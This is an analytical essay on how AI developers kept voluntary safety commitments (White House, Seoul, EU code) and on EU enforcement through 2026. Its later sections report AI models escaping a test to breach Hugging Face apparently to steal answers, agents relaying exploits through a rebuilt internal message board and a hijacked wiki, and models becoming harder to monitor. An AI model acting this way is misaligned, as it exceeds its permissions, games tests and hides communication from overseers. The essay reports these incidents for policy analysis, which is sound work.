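The companies agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities with help from outside experts, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, study the harm AI might do to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

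In July 2023 the promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model, so the promises could apply to companies well behind the leaders. The companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

Nobody was responsible for checking whether developers kept these promises. The Associated Press noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that some commitments called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The US accord of 2026 at least requires each company to hire an auditor.

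The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required a specific document by a specific date. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and Minimax joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework had to set thresholds for "intolerable" risk, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model that exceeded them. A company that later changed its approach had to publicly explain what changed and why, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

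### How many White House promises did companies keep?

In the most thorough study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no checks based on their wording, then looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. They ignored news reports, leaks and outside research. A company got a point for each check its own documents showed it had met, and no point if the documents fell short or the researchers found none.

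Two researchers scored every check separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 results, or 76 per cent. This is modest for yes-or-no questions, where two people scoring by coin flip would agree about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises, such as "protecting children" and "empowering trust and safety teams". The whole team then settled the disagreements by discussion.

Anthropic's score for the security of model weights shows how the method works. This commitment has three checks:

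1. **Does the company protect its weights with suitable cybersecurity?** Yes. Anthropic described several measures for this purpose, including controls that need two people to act together.
2. **Does it have a programme to detect threats from insiders?** Yes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy refers to one.
3. **Does it limit access to staff who need the weights for their work?** No. The policy covers tools for managing access but doesn't specifically apply them to weights.

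Anthropic earned two out of three points on this commitment, or 67 per cent, and 22 points on the others, for a total of 24 out of 30, or 80 per cent. If the researchers had been more generous on the third check, Anthropic would have tied with OpenAI for first place, so small gaps between companies mean very little.

OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic, Google (77 per cent) and Microsoft (73 per cent). Apple scored lowest at 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the evidence cut-off. The mean was 53.3 per cent, which Wang and colleagues give as 54 per cent in the abstract of the conference version.

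| Commitment | Number of checks | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

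The last row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. The abstract gives a mean of 17 per cent, with eleven companies scoring zero, but the results section gives 22.9 per cent. The difference is due to Palantir, which the text lists among the eleven even though it has all three points in the detailed scores. If those points are correct, ten companies scored zero. Weight security is the lowest-scoring commitment with either figure.

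Companies did best on promises that suited their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

The first seven signatories scored 69 per cent on average, and the eight that joined in September 2023 scored 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. The study includes no companies that hadn't signed and no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show whether the promises changed the companies' behaviour.

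### How scoring disclosure differs from scoring conduct

Scores based on disclosure are too low when companies do more than they publish, because a promise kept privately gets the same zero as a broken one. This is most likely for security, where a detailed description could help an attacker. Amazon, for example, got no point for detecting insider threats because the researchers found no evidence specific to Nova, its family of models. As one of the world's largest cloud companies, Amazon very likely has a programme to detect them.

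Meta scored zero for weight security, but the commitment covers only weights that a company keeps private or hasn't yet released, and at the time Meta gave away the weights of its main models. Meta still had to protect those models before their release, though it had less to protect afterwards than OpenAI did.

Other features of the method push scores up. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically got all four points for marking such content. Excluding those four checks would lower the score of one such company, Anthropic, from 80 to 77 per cent. The researchers also accepted companies' statements as true and gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes some child exploitation impossible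 to detect.

The overall mean could therefore be wrong in either direction, but the score for weight security almost certainly understates what the companies did. The score for public reporting is the most reliable because the companies' promise was to disclose information. Anthropic got all seven points. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft got five each, and Apple got one. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, lost two points for not reporting its flagship model's limitations and suitable uses, both of which it could easily have published.

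#### Where companies and researchers disagreed

Several companies published accounts of how they had kept the commitments, and Wang and colleagues rejected some of their claims. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. The researchers' reading is more convincing, because public reporting is a separate commitment and under Meta's reading one document could fulfil both. The dispute had little effect on Meta's score, since Meta got three of the four points for information sharing on other grounds.

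Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, as evidence that it encouraged reports from third parties. The researchers gave it no point because Salesforce hadn't said that the programme covered its AI systems, which would have been easy to state if it was true.

In both cases the company decided for itself what its promise meant and then announced that it had kept that promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as sufficient evidence and require a public report, for instance after six months. They single out Anthropic's web page, which matches each commitment to the company's actions, as a good model. They also note that such a page doesn't prove the actions were enough.

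More recent evidence is patchy. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute credited Google with strong watermarking and Meta with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but found that almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use". This doesn't clearly break the White House promise, which concerned testing for major public releases. But if a model can do serious damage inside the company, testing that finishes this late may not prevent it.

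### Who published a safety framework?

| What the company published | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| A draft in February 2025 and a final version in August | xAI |
| A narrower document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

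Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks well before the deadline, and the other companies in the first row had theirs no more than a few weeks after it. xAI's draft probably shouldn't count because it covered only future models, and without it xAI was about six months late. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR treats neither document as the kind of framework for managing severe risks that the companies had promised.

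Four of the six companies that had published no framework had signed at the original summit rather than joining later, so they had almost nine months to write one. Two of these four, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had none in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. Mistral had meanwhile signed the EU code, which also requires a framework but lets companies give it to the regulator without publishing it in full.

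The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, judged that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. The ten included xAI, Mistral and Meta, although Meta had published a framework on time. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F.

### How strong are the frameworks?

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, examined the twelve published frameworks in much more detail. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, and they used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

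- **Identifying risks**, including ones that nobody has listed before.
- **Analysing risks**, including how much risk the company will accept and what measurements would show that a model exceeds it.
- **Treating risks** with security, safeguards against misuse, and evidence that a model is under control.
- **Governing risks**, meaning who decides, who can object, and who audits the result.

For each criterion, a company could score from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. Companies scored higher for firm promises than for vague ones. On external audits, for instance, G42 got 90 per cent for promising an annual audit of its compliance. Anthropic got 75 per cent because it promised roughly annual reviews but limited them to checking whether it had followed its procedures. Google got 10 per cent for saying it might involve outside experts.

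Overall scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. The next table shows these scores for ten large developers, along with their White House scores and the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades for safety frameworks.

| Company | White House score (Wang and colleagues) | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
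|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C− |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

The percentages in the two middle columns aren't comparable. A White House score is the share of promised actions that a company could document, while a framework score measures a company's policy against a standard that no AI company had agreed to meet. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. Google's framework score of 20 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much of its promise it kept.

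Some of the criteria bear directly on what companies promised in Seoul. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining its risk tolerance in terms an outsider could check, and most relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable". A threshold is of little use if nobody outside the company can tell when a model has crossed it, though a company could argue that the Seoul text never asked for numbers. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development, whereas the Seoul promise was simply not to proceed.

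Companies scored lowest on safeguards against losing control of a model, with a median of 6 per cent. They mostly described research they planned to do, which is understandable because nobody yet has a reliable method. The gaps in governance are harder to excuse, because the methods are better known. Seven of the twelve companies did not mention internal audit, which is routine in banking. A company could have scored 54 per cent overall, three times the median overall score, by matching the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion.

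Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies wrote, so a company could score well by promising a lot and doing little. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24 per cent. This doesn't affect the ranking of the big developers, but knowing what the graders wanted may have helped G42.

In its mid-2025 index, the Future of Life Institute had also graded five of the developers in the table. Four have since improved, including Anthropic, which rose from C to B−, while xAI fell from D+ to D. These grades are only loosely comparable because the panel of reviewers changed. The index also isn't fully independent of the earlier study, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading.

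### How companies rewrote their frameworks

The grades improved, but they don't show that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each weakened at least one promise when they revised their published frameworks.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google: updating the case that a model is safe | It "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google: threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Faster progress than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
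| xAI: telling law enforcement about a threat | Notify "immediately" | "May notify" |
| OpenAI: new kinds of risk | A dedicated team effort to find them | No equivalent commitment |
| Anthropic: pausing when safeguards fall short | Pause regardless of what others do | Consider pausing, depending on competitors |

#### Google and OpenAI

Google's third version had less exact thresholds than the one it replaced. It also stopped naming the internal councils that would review Google's decisions and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, although the Seoul commitments required one.

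The same rewrite that made Google's promises vaguer also made its framework cover more risks. The Future of Life Institute credited Google with adding manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) and the risks of using models internally. Google became the only company in the SaferAI study to cover all four risk areas the researchers looked for.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision was similarly mixed. Besides dropping persuasion, OpenAI abandoned the search for unknown risks, even though the first version had described its list of tracked risks as "almost certainly not exhaustive". But the new version divides the danger of autonomous models into more specific risks, such as sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. One of the institute's reviewers objected that the new version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to what competitors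 do.

#### xAI's missing thresholds

xAI's changes are the most troubling because of their timing. Its draft of February 2025 included example thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and it did so without a model card. In August it published the final framework without those thresholds. xAI also replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give them information.

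One innocent explanation is that xAI concluded that the provisional figures were badly chosen. A draft also binds a company less than a finished policy, so releasing Grok 4 may not have broken any rule that xAI had adopted. But outsiders can't tell a correction from an excuse unless the company explains itself, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear explanation here either.

#### Anthropic's pause

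Anthropic made the most important change in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards weren't good enough for a model. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained its reasoning publicly and at length, while Google and xAI did not explain their changes.

Anthropic had already made part of this argument in the previous version. It wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because its own model would then add little risk. If it did so, it said, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

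The institute's reviewers were not persuaded, and one wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index recommends that Anthropic reverse it, but also gives the company the best framework grade of any, partly because the policy provides for external reviews of its risk reports. The earlier audits had covered only procedure, so Anthropic seems to have accepted stronger outside scrutiny while weakening its promise to pause.

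Whether the change broke the Seoul commitments depends on how much they allow companies to revise. Anthropic gave its reasons publicly, as the commitments require. But the commitments allow a company to change how it meets the agreed outcomes, and one of those outcomes was holding back a model whose risks are intolerable. On that reading, explaining the decision publicly doesn't excuse dropping the promise. This seems the better reading, because otherwise a signatory could abandon everything it had agreed to by publishing its reasons.

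#### Promises that depend on competitors

The case for such conditions is that a company that stops alone may achieve little. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later, the public is hardly safer, and the more careful company has lost customers and influence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage when competitors are less strict.

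Google's framework now allows it to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. If its competitors do the same, the level of risk they all accept can keep rising. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each allows itself to release one up to 10 per cent more dangerous than the riskiest already available. After eight releases, the riskiest model could be 1.1⁸, or about 2.1, times as dangerous as the one they started from, without either company breaking its own rule.

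A condition of this kind could work if someone verified what every company was doing, but the Seoul commitments created no body to do that. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. All three required that competitors in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that others could verify. In Seoul, the same three companies had promised to hold back dangerous models and had not made that promise depend on what competitors did.

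## What have developers done since signing or refusing the EU code?

Sixteen months after the first signatures, outsiders can check only part of what signatories of the EU code have done, because signatories send most of the code's paperwork to the AI Office in confidence. Judging by what is public, they don't clearly behave better than Meta or xAI. Several large developers published summaries of their training data only shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring after its own models broke into another company's systems.

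### What the public can see

| Document | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | The AI Office. The public gets a summary only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. |
| Model Report | The AI Office, with a public summary on a similar condition |
| Technical documentation of the model | The AI Office, on request |
| Serious incident report | The AI Office |
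| Copyright policy | The company. The code encourages it to publish a summary. |
| Summary of training content | Everyone. The Act requires it from all providers, whether or not they signed. |

Most large developers have a public safety policy, although Mistral still had none in June 2026. The public policy may differ from the Framework that the company gives the AI Office. Several companies wrote their policies before the code existed, and the regulator's copy may be longer and more candid. OpenAI explains the connection on a help page that refers customers to its Frontier Governance Framework. That document builds on its older Preparedness Framework and explains how its safety practices match new legal requirements, including the EU code.

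OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, published on 31 July 2026, two days before the enforcement powers began. It lists testing before release, system cards, a network of outside testers and work with the American and British government testing bodies. Much of this was already in the statement OpenAI made when it agreed to sign, and the main addition is the Frontier Governance Framework. The account therefore mostly supports the explanation that OpenAI signed up to practices it already followed.

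The account also leaves out two awkward subjects. It describes the code as a framework for "transparency, safety, and security" and never mentions copyright, although OpenAI signed that chapter too. It presents cybersecurity as an example of good governance in practice but doesn't mention that OpenAI had admitted ten days earlier that its models broke into Hugging Face.

System cards are the closest public equivalent of Model Reports, and they show how much a company decides for itself. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused to attempt a dangerous task in a test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success at the task, which errs on the side of overestimating the danger. OpenAI also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but it released the model anyway and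 treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard.

OpenAI disclosed both decisions. The first is clearly cautious. The second is a judgement about acceptable risk, which a Model Report must justify in detail, so the AI Office should have a longer argument for it than the public does. Martino Lena objects that even the regulator depends on companies to decide which judgements are worth reporting. Lena wants the next version of the code to include a public list of the points where developers make such judgements.

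Copyright policies are the hardest documents to judge from outside because developers don't have to publish them. The Commission seems to have had trouble too. Euractiv reported that some of the formal requests the Commission sent in August 2026 went to developers that had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

### Training-data summaries

The summary of training content is the best public test, because every provider must publish one using the same template. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025.

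The large developers initially did a poor job of publishing summaries of their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised three signatories for releasing new models without proper summaries. It also called the official template weak because it accepts broad ranges instead of exact figures. Tech Policy Press later reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had failed to publish a summary. Shortly before enforcement began, Maynard found that Anthropic, Mistral and xAI still hadn't used the template and were describing their training data in a paragraph of a model card.

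By 7 August 2026 all of these companies had published at least one summary. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports a search for summaries by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin. Going by the figures in the title, developers had published about two-thirds of the summaries the researchers thought were due. Most of the 38 summaries they graded got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness.

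| Company | Signed the Transparency and Copyright chapters? | What the lab found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | A summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Google | Yes | One document for a whole family of models, despite large differences between them |
| Anthropic | Yes | A separate summary for each model, but vague dates for data collection |
| Microsoft | Yes | A statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content |
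| Mistral | Yes | A separate summary for each model, but no names for its web crawlers |
| xAI | No | A summary for Grok that lists no measures for removing child sexual abuse material |

No company named the specific websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Mistral's omission is also awkward because it signed the Copyright chapter, whose signatories promise to obey robots.txt. A website's owner can single out one company's crawler in that file only if they know the crawler's name.

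The lab applied its own reading of the Act, and some of the gaps may be lawful. It accepts, for example, that OpenAI might not need a separate summary for Sol if Luna is the underlying model. But Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that the Commission also questioned whether the leading companies' disclosures met the law.

Signing made no visible difference to when these summaries appeared. OpenAI and Google had accepted every chapter, while xAI had rejected the two on documentation and copyright. All three missed the original date but had published something by the week the Commission gained the power to fine them. The summary is a requirement of the Act rather than the code, so this doesn't show that the code's own measures had no effect, but it counts against the idea that signatories are generally more diligent about the law.

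Chinese developers did worse than either group. The AI Accountability Lab found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax.

### How the AI Office has supervised the code

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 January | The Signatory Taskforce meets for the first time |
| 2 August | The enforcement powers begin, and the AI Office has channels for complaints and whistleblowers |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
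| October | News outlets report requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents |
| 28 October | The Commission publishes a report on how to interpret one of the code's commitments |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies |

The Taskforce took six months to meet. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model developers see EU launch task force* that its members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and that it coordinates on guidance, technical developments and research.

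Signatories needed some of that guidance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a study of Commitment 8, which requires a signatory to decide who in the company oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who checks that the system works. It came out more than fifteen months after the code and includes a detailed checklist. The need for a checklist suggests that the commitment went beyond what companies already did.

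The AI Office does most of its supervision in private. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, by the European Commission, calls the office's talks with developers "technical compliance dialogues". They are meant to improve how companies assess and mitigate risks. They may well have done so, but they leave no public record, so outsiders cannot tell which practices changed.

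#### The requests of August 2026

Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission's first formal requests included safety questions for some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they protect their models and physical infrastructure from theft by people or AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler describes these as additional questions, under Article 55, for providers of models with systemic risk.

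More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission hasn't named them. But it listed only 21 full signatories at the time, plus xAI, so at least nine of the companies weren't on its list.

Virkkunen said the Commission did not send the safety questions to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. If those providers were cooperative signatories, the Commission kept its promise of lighter supervision. Outsiders can't confirm this without knowing which providers they were, and a company could presumably be in close contact without having signed. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, then risks a fine for not answering.

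#### Complaints and whistleblowers

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the AI Office's three reporting channels. Anyone can complain about the provider of an AI system that the office supervises. People who work with a developer can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can report the model's developer.

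None of these channels is clearly meant for a novelist who thinks a company trained a model on pirated books. Signatories of the Copyright chapter must run their own complaints procedure, which the novelist could use. Meta and xAI made no such commitment under the code.

#### What has happened since October

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office requested information from the two companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-6 Astra.

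Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to Stanciuc's summary of a Bloomberg report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. If proceedings open, the first developers to face them will be two that signed every chapter. That probably reflects which companies had publicly known incidents more than it reflects the value of a signature.

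### Is enforcement too slow and short of staff?

The numbers support the complaint about staff. Before the powers began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all of them joined the safety staff, that would make 78, and the experts who drafted the safety chapter had asked for 100. A think tank, Pour Demain, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

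Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen replied, in part, that the office could draw on the Commission's cybersecurity unit and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Virkkunen also pointed out that from August companies would have to answer requests and, where necessary, open their models to inspection. The Commission has since added a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford.

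Compulsory powers save the office from having to chase reluctant companies, but they also produce more documents, and somebody has to check whether the answers are true. An open letter from three civil society groups, summarised by Uuk, argues that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results independently. The lack of such checks seems the most important gap, because the regulator can rely much less on a company's claims if it can't rerun the tests.

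The complaint about speed is weaker. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, said the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, responded to such criticism in September by saying the Act was "fully enforced" and the Commission could even recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as telling developers to "get their house in order".

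The office sent its first requests 22 days after gaining the power to do so, and may open formal proceedings within about five months. The Commission's case against X under the Digital Services Act took about two years from opening to fine. Critics have a stronger argument about the previous year, when developers released models without the required summaries and the Commission could do little more than ask for them, because lawmakers had chosen to delay its enforcement powers when they wrote the AI Act.

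### A test case: the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers. The attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models also used exposed passwords and other weaknesses to get into four other platforms, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026).

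In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters summarises what two OpenAI employees told a security conference in August. Copies of the model shared working exploits with one another by using an internal software tool as a message board. OpenAI found the board and wiped it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. OpenAI's monitoring had missed all this, and staff noticed it only about two months later because of an unrelated outage.

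The code requires signatories to deal with cyberattacks and loss of control. The breach raises the question of whether OpenAI did so adequately, which is hard to answer without the Model Report. A narrower question is whether OpenAI reported the breach as the code requires.

#### Did OpenAI have to report it?

The code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, while the Act requires reports "without undue delay". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether either rule covered this breach.

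Küsters argues that the rules probably didn't apply. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and Article 55's duties apply to models already on it. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had never released.

But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. The European Digital SME Alliance, a trade association for small technology companies, points out that Sol was a finished product on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. The argument is stronger for Sol than for the research model, because an exemption for testing before release doesn't obviously cover a model that is already out. Whether the duty also covers the research model remains unclear. The Commission hasn't settled the matter publicly, but according to Stanciuc, people familiar with its thinking said the incidents could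 count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

#### Did OpenAI report it in time?

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before the news became public, Foo reported on 31 July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials' account contradicts Benifei's, unless he meant only that Parliament and the public heard of it from the blog post.

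OpenAI met the code's five-day deadline for telling the Commission if it first realised on or after 16 July that its models were involved, but it may have been late if it knew earlier. The AI Office can demand the company's internal timeline, which would show when it knew. The breach also happened during the year in which the Commission had promised to treat signatories that did not fully comply as acting in good faith.

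OpenAI's conduct therefore looks roughly compliant, but the code is only one possible reason for it. Hugging Face had already published its account and reported the intrusion to the police, so OpenAI had a strong reason to come forward before investigators identified it as responsible.

#### The German wiki

In a second incident, in spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, weeks after its leadership learned of it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

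OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, but Regnier wouldn't say when. He added that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company will take. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so it is unclear whether any of the code's deadlines applied. This is a weakness in the code, because an AI system that sets up its own channel of communication is a warning sign of losing control, but the deadlines are tied mainly to damage that has already happened.

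The public first learned of both incidents from someone other than OpenAI. Neither the code nor the Act can make a company report an incident it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI's monitoring initially missed both.

At the end of July, nine or ten days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and broken into three organisations. Like OpenAI, Anthropic briefed the Commission before going public. Borak also mentions a hacking incident involving a Meta model, but it isn't publicly known when or how Meta told the Commission.

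### How do Meta and xAI compare?

Meta's safety policy has improved about as much as the policies of the companies that signed the safety chapter. The table below shows the Future of Life Institute's grades for safety frameworks from mid-2025 and July 2026. The last column counts steps on the grading scale, so a move from D+ to C− is one step.

| Company | Safety and Security chapter | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
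|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | C | B− | +2 |
| Google | Signed | D+ | C | +2 |
| OpenAI | Signed | C | C+ | +1 |
| xAI | Signed | D+ | D | −1 |
| Meta | Refused | D+ | C− | +1 |

The four signatories' grades rose by one step on average, (2 + 2 + 1 − 1) ÷ 4, and the grade of Meta, which refused to sign, also rose by one. This is very weak evidence because the comparison includes only one refuser and the panel of reviewers changed. The grades also measure published policies, not conduct. Still, if signing had a large effect on those policies, xAI's grade should not have fallen while Meta's rose.

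Meta and three of these signatories have also loosened their promises to stop development. The signatories still have to justify their revised promises to the AI Office, which could be awkward for Anthropic.

Outsiders can see almost nothing of how Meta is complying by means other than the code, because the Commission keeps such submissions confidential. Meta's published Advanced AI Scaling Framework could be part of its case, but outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office has accepted Meta's approach, asked for changes or not yet decided.

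Refusers also have the simpler option of keeping a product out of Europe, which Meta had done before the code existed. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, gave companies based in the EU no rights to its image-reading models. Meta's Muse agent has been slower to reach Europe than other markets. Κωστάκη (2026), in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*, reported on 30 November that Meta had told the Commission the agent would soon be available in the EU too.

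The AI Act may have contributed to that delay, but other EU laws on data and online platforms may have too. The Act requires developers to notify the Commission about their most advanced models, so Meta's advance notice is not evidence that it is being unusually helpful.

xAI is harder to classify because it signed one chapter. It has a published safety policy, and it produced a training-data summary when the others did. Its record resembles a reluctant signatory's more than a refuser's, and the omission of child sexual abuse material from its Grok summary is among the more serious gaps that the AI Accountability Lab found.

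### Did the code cause any of these changes?

Soon after the signings, several other events gave developers reasons to follow practices like those in the code. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets rules on safety frameworks and requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. It covers Meta and xAI as well as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Its duties were due to begin in 2027, so it could have influenced companies in 2026 only if they prepared early.

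| Change | Does it point to the code? | Rival cause |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data summaries by August 2026 | Hardly, since xAI published one too | The start of fines under the Act |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, because it explains how OpenAI's practices match the code | Other new laws, including California's |
| Early briefings to the Commission about incidents | Partly, because the code sets deadlines | The Act's own duty to report, and discovery by outsiders |
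| OpenAI's pause and stricter monitoring | Hardly | The Hugging Face breach |
| Anthropic's promise to host outside evaluators | Hardly, since the code already required outside evaluation | Public pressure |

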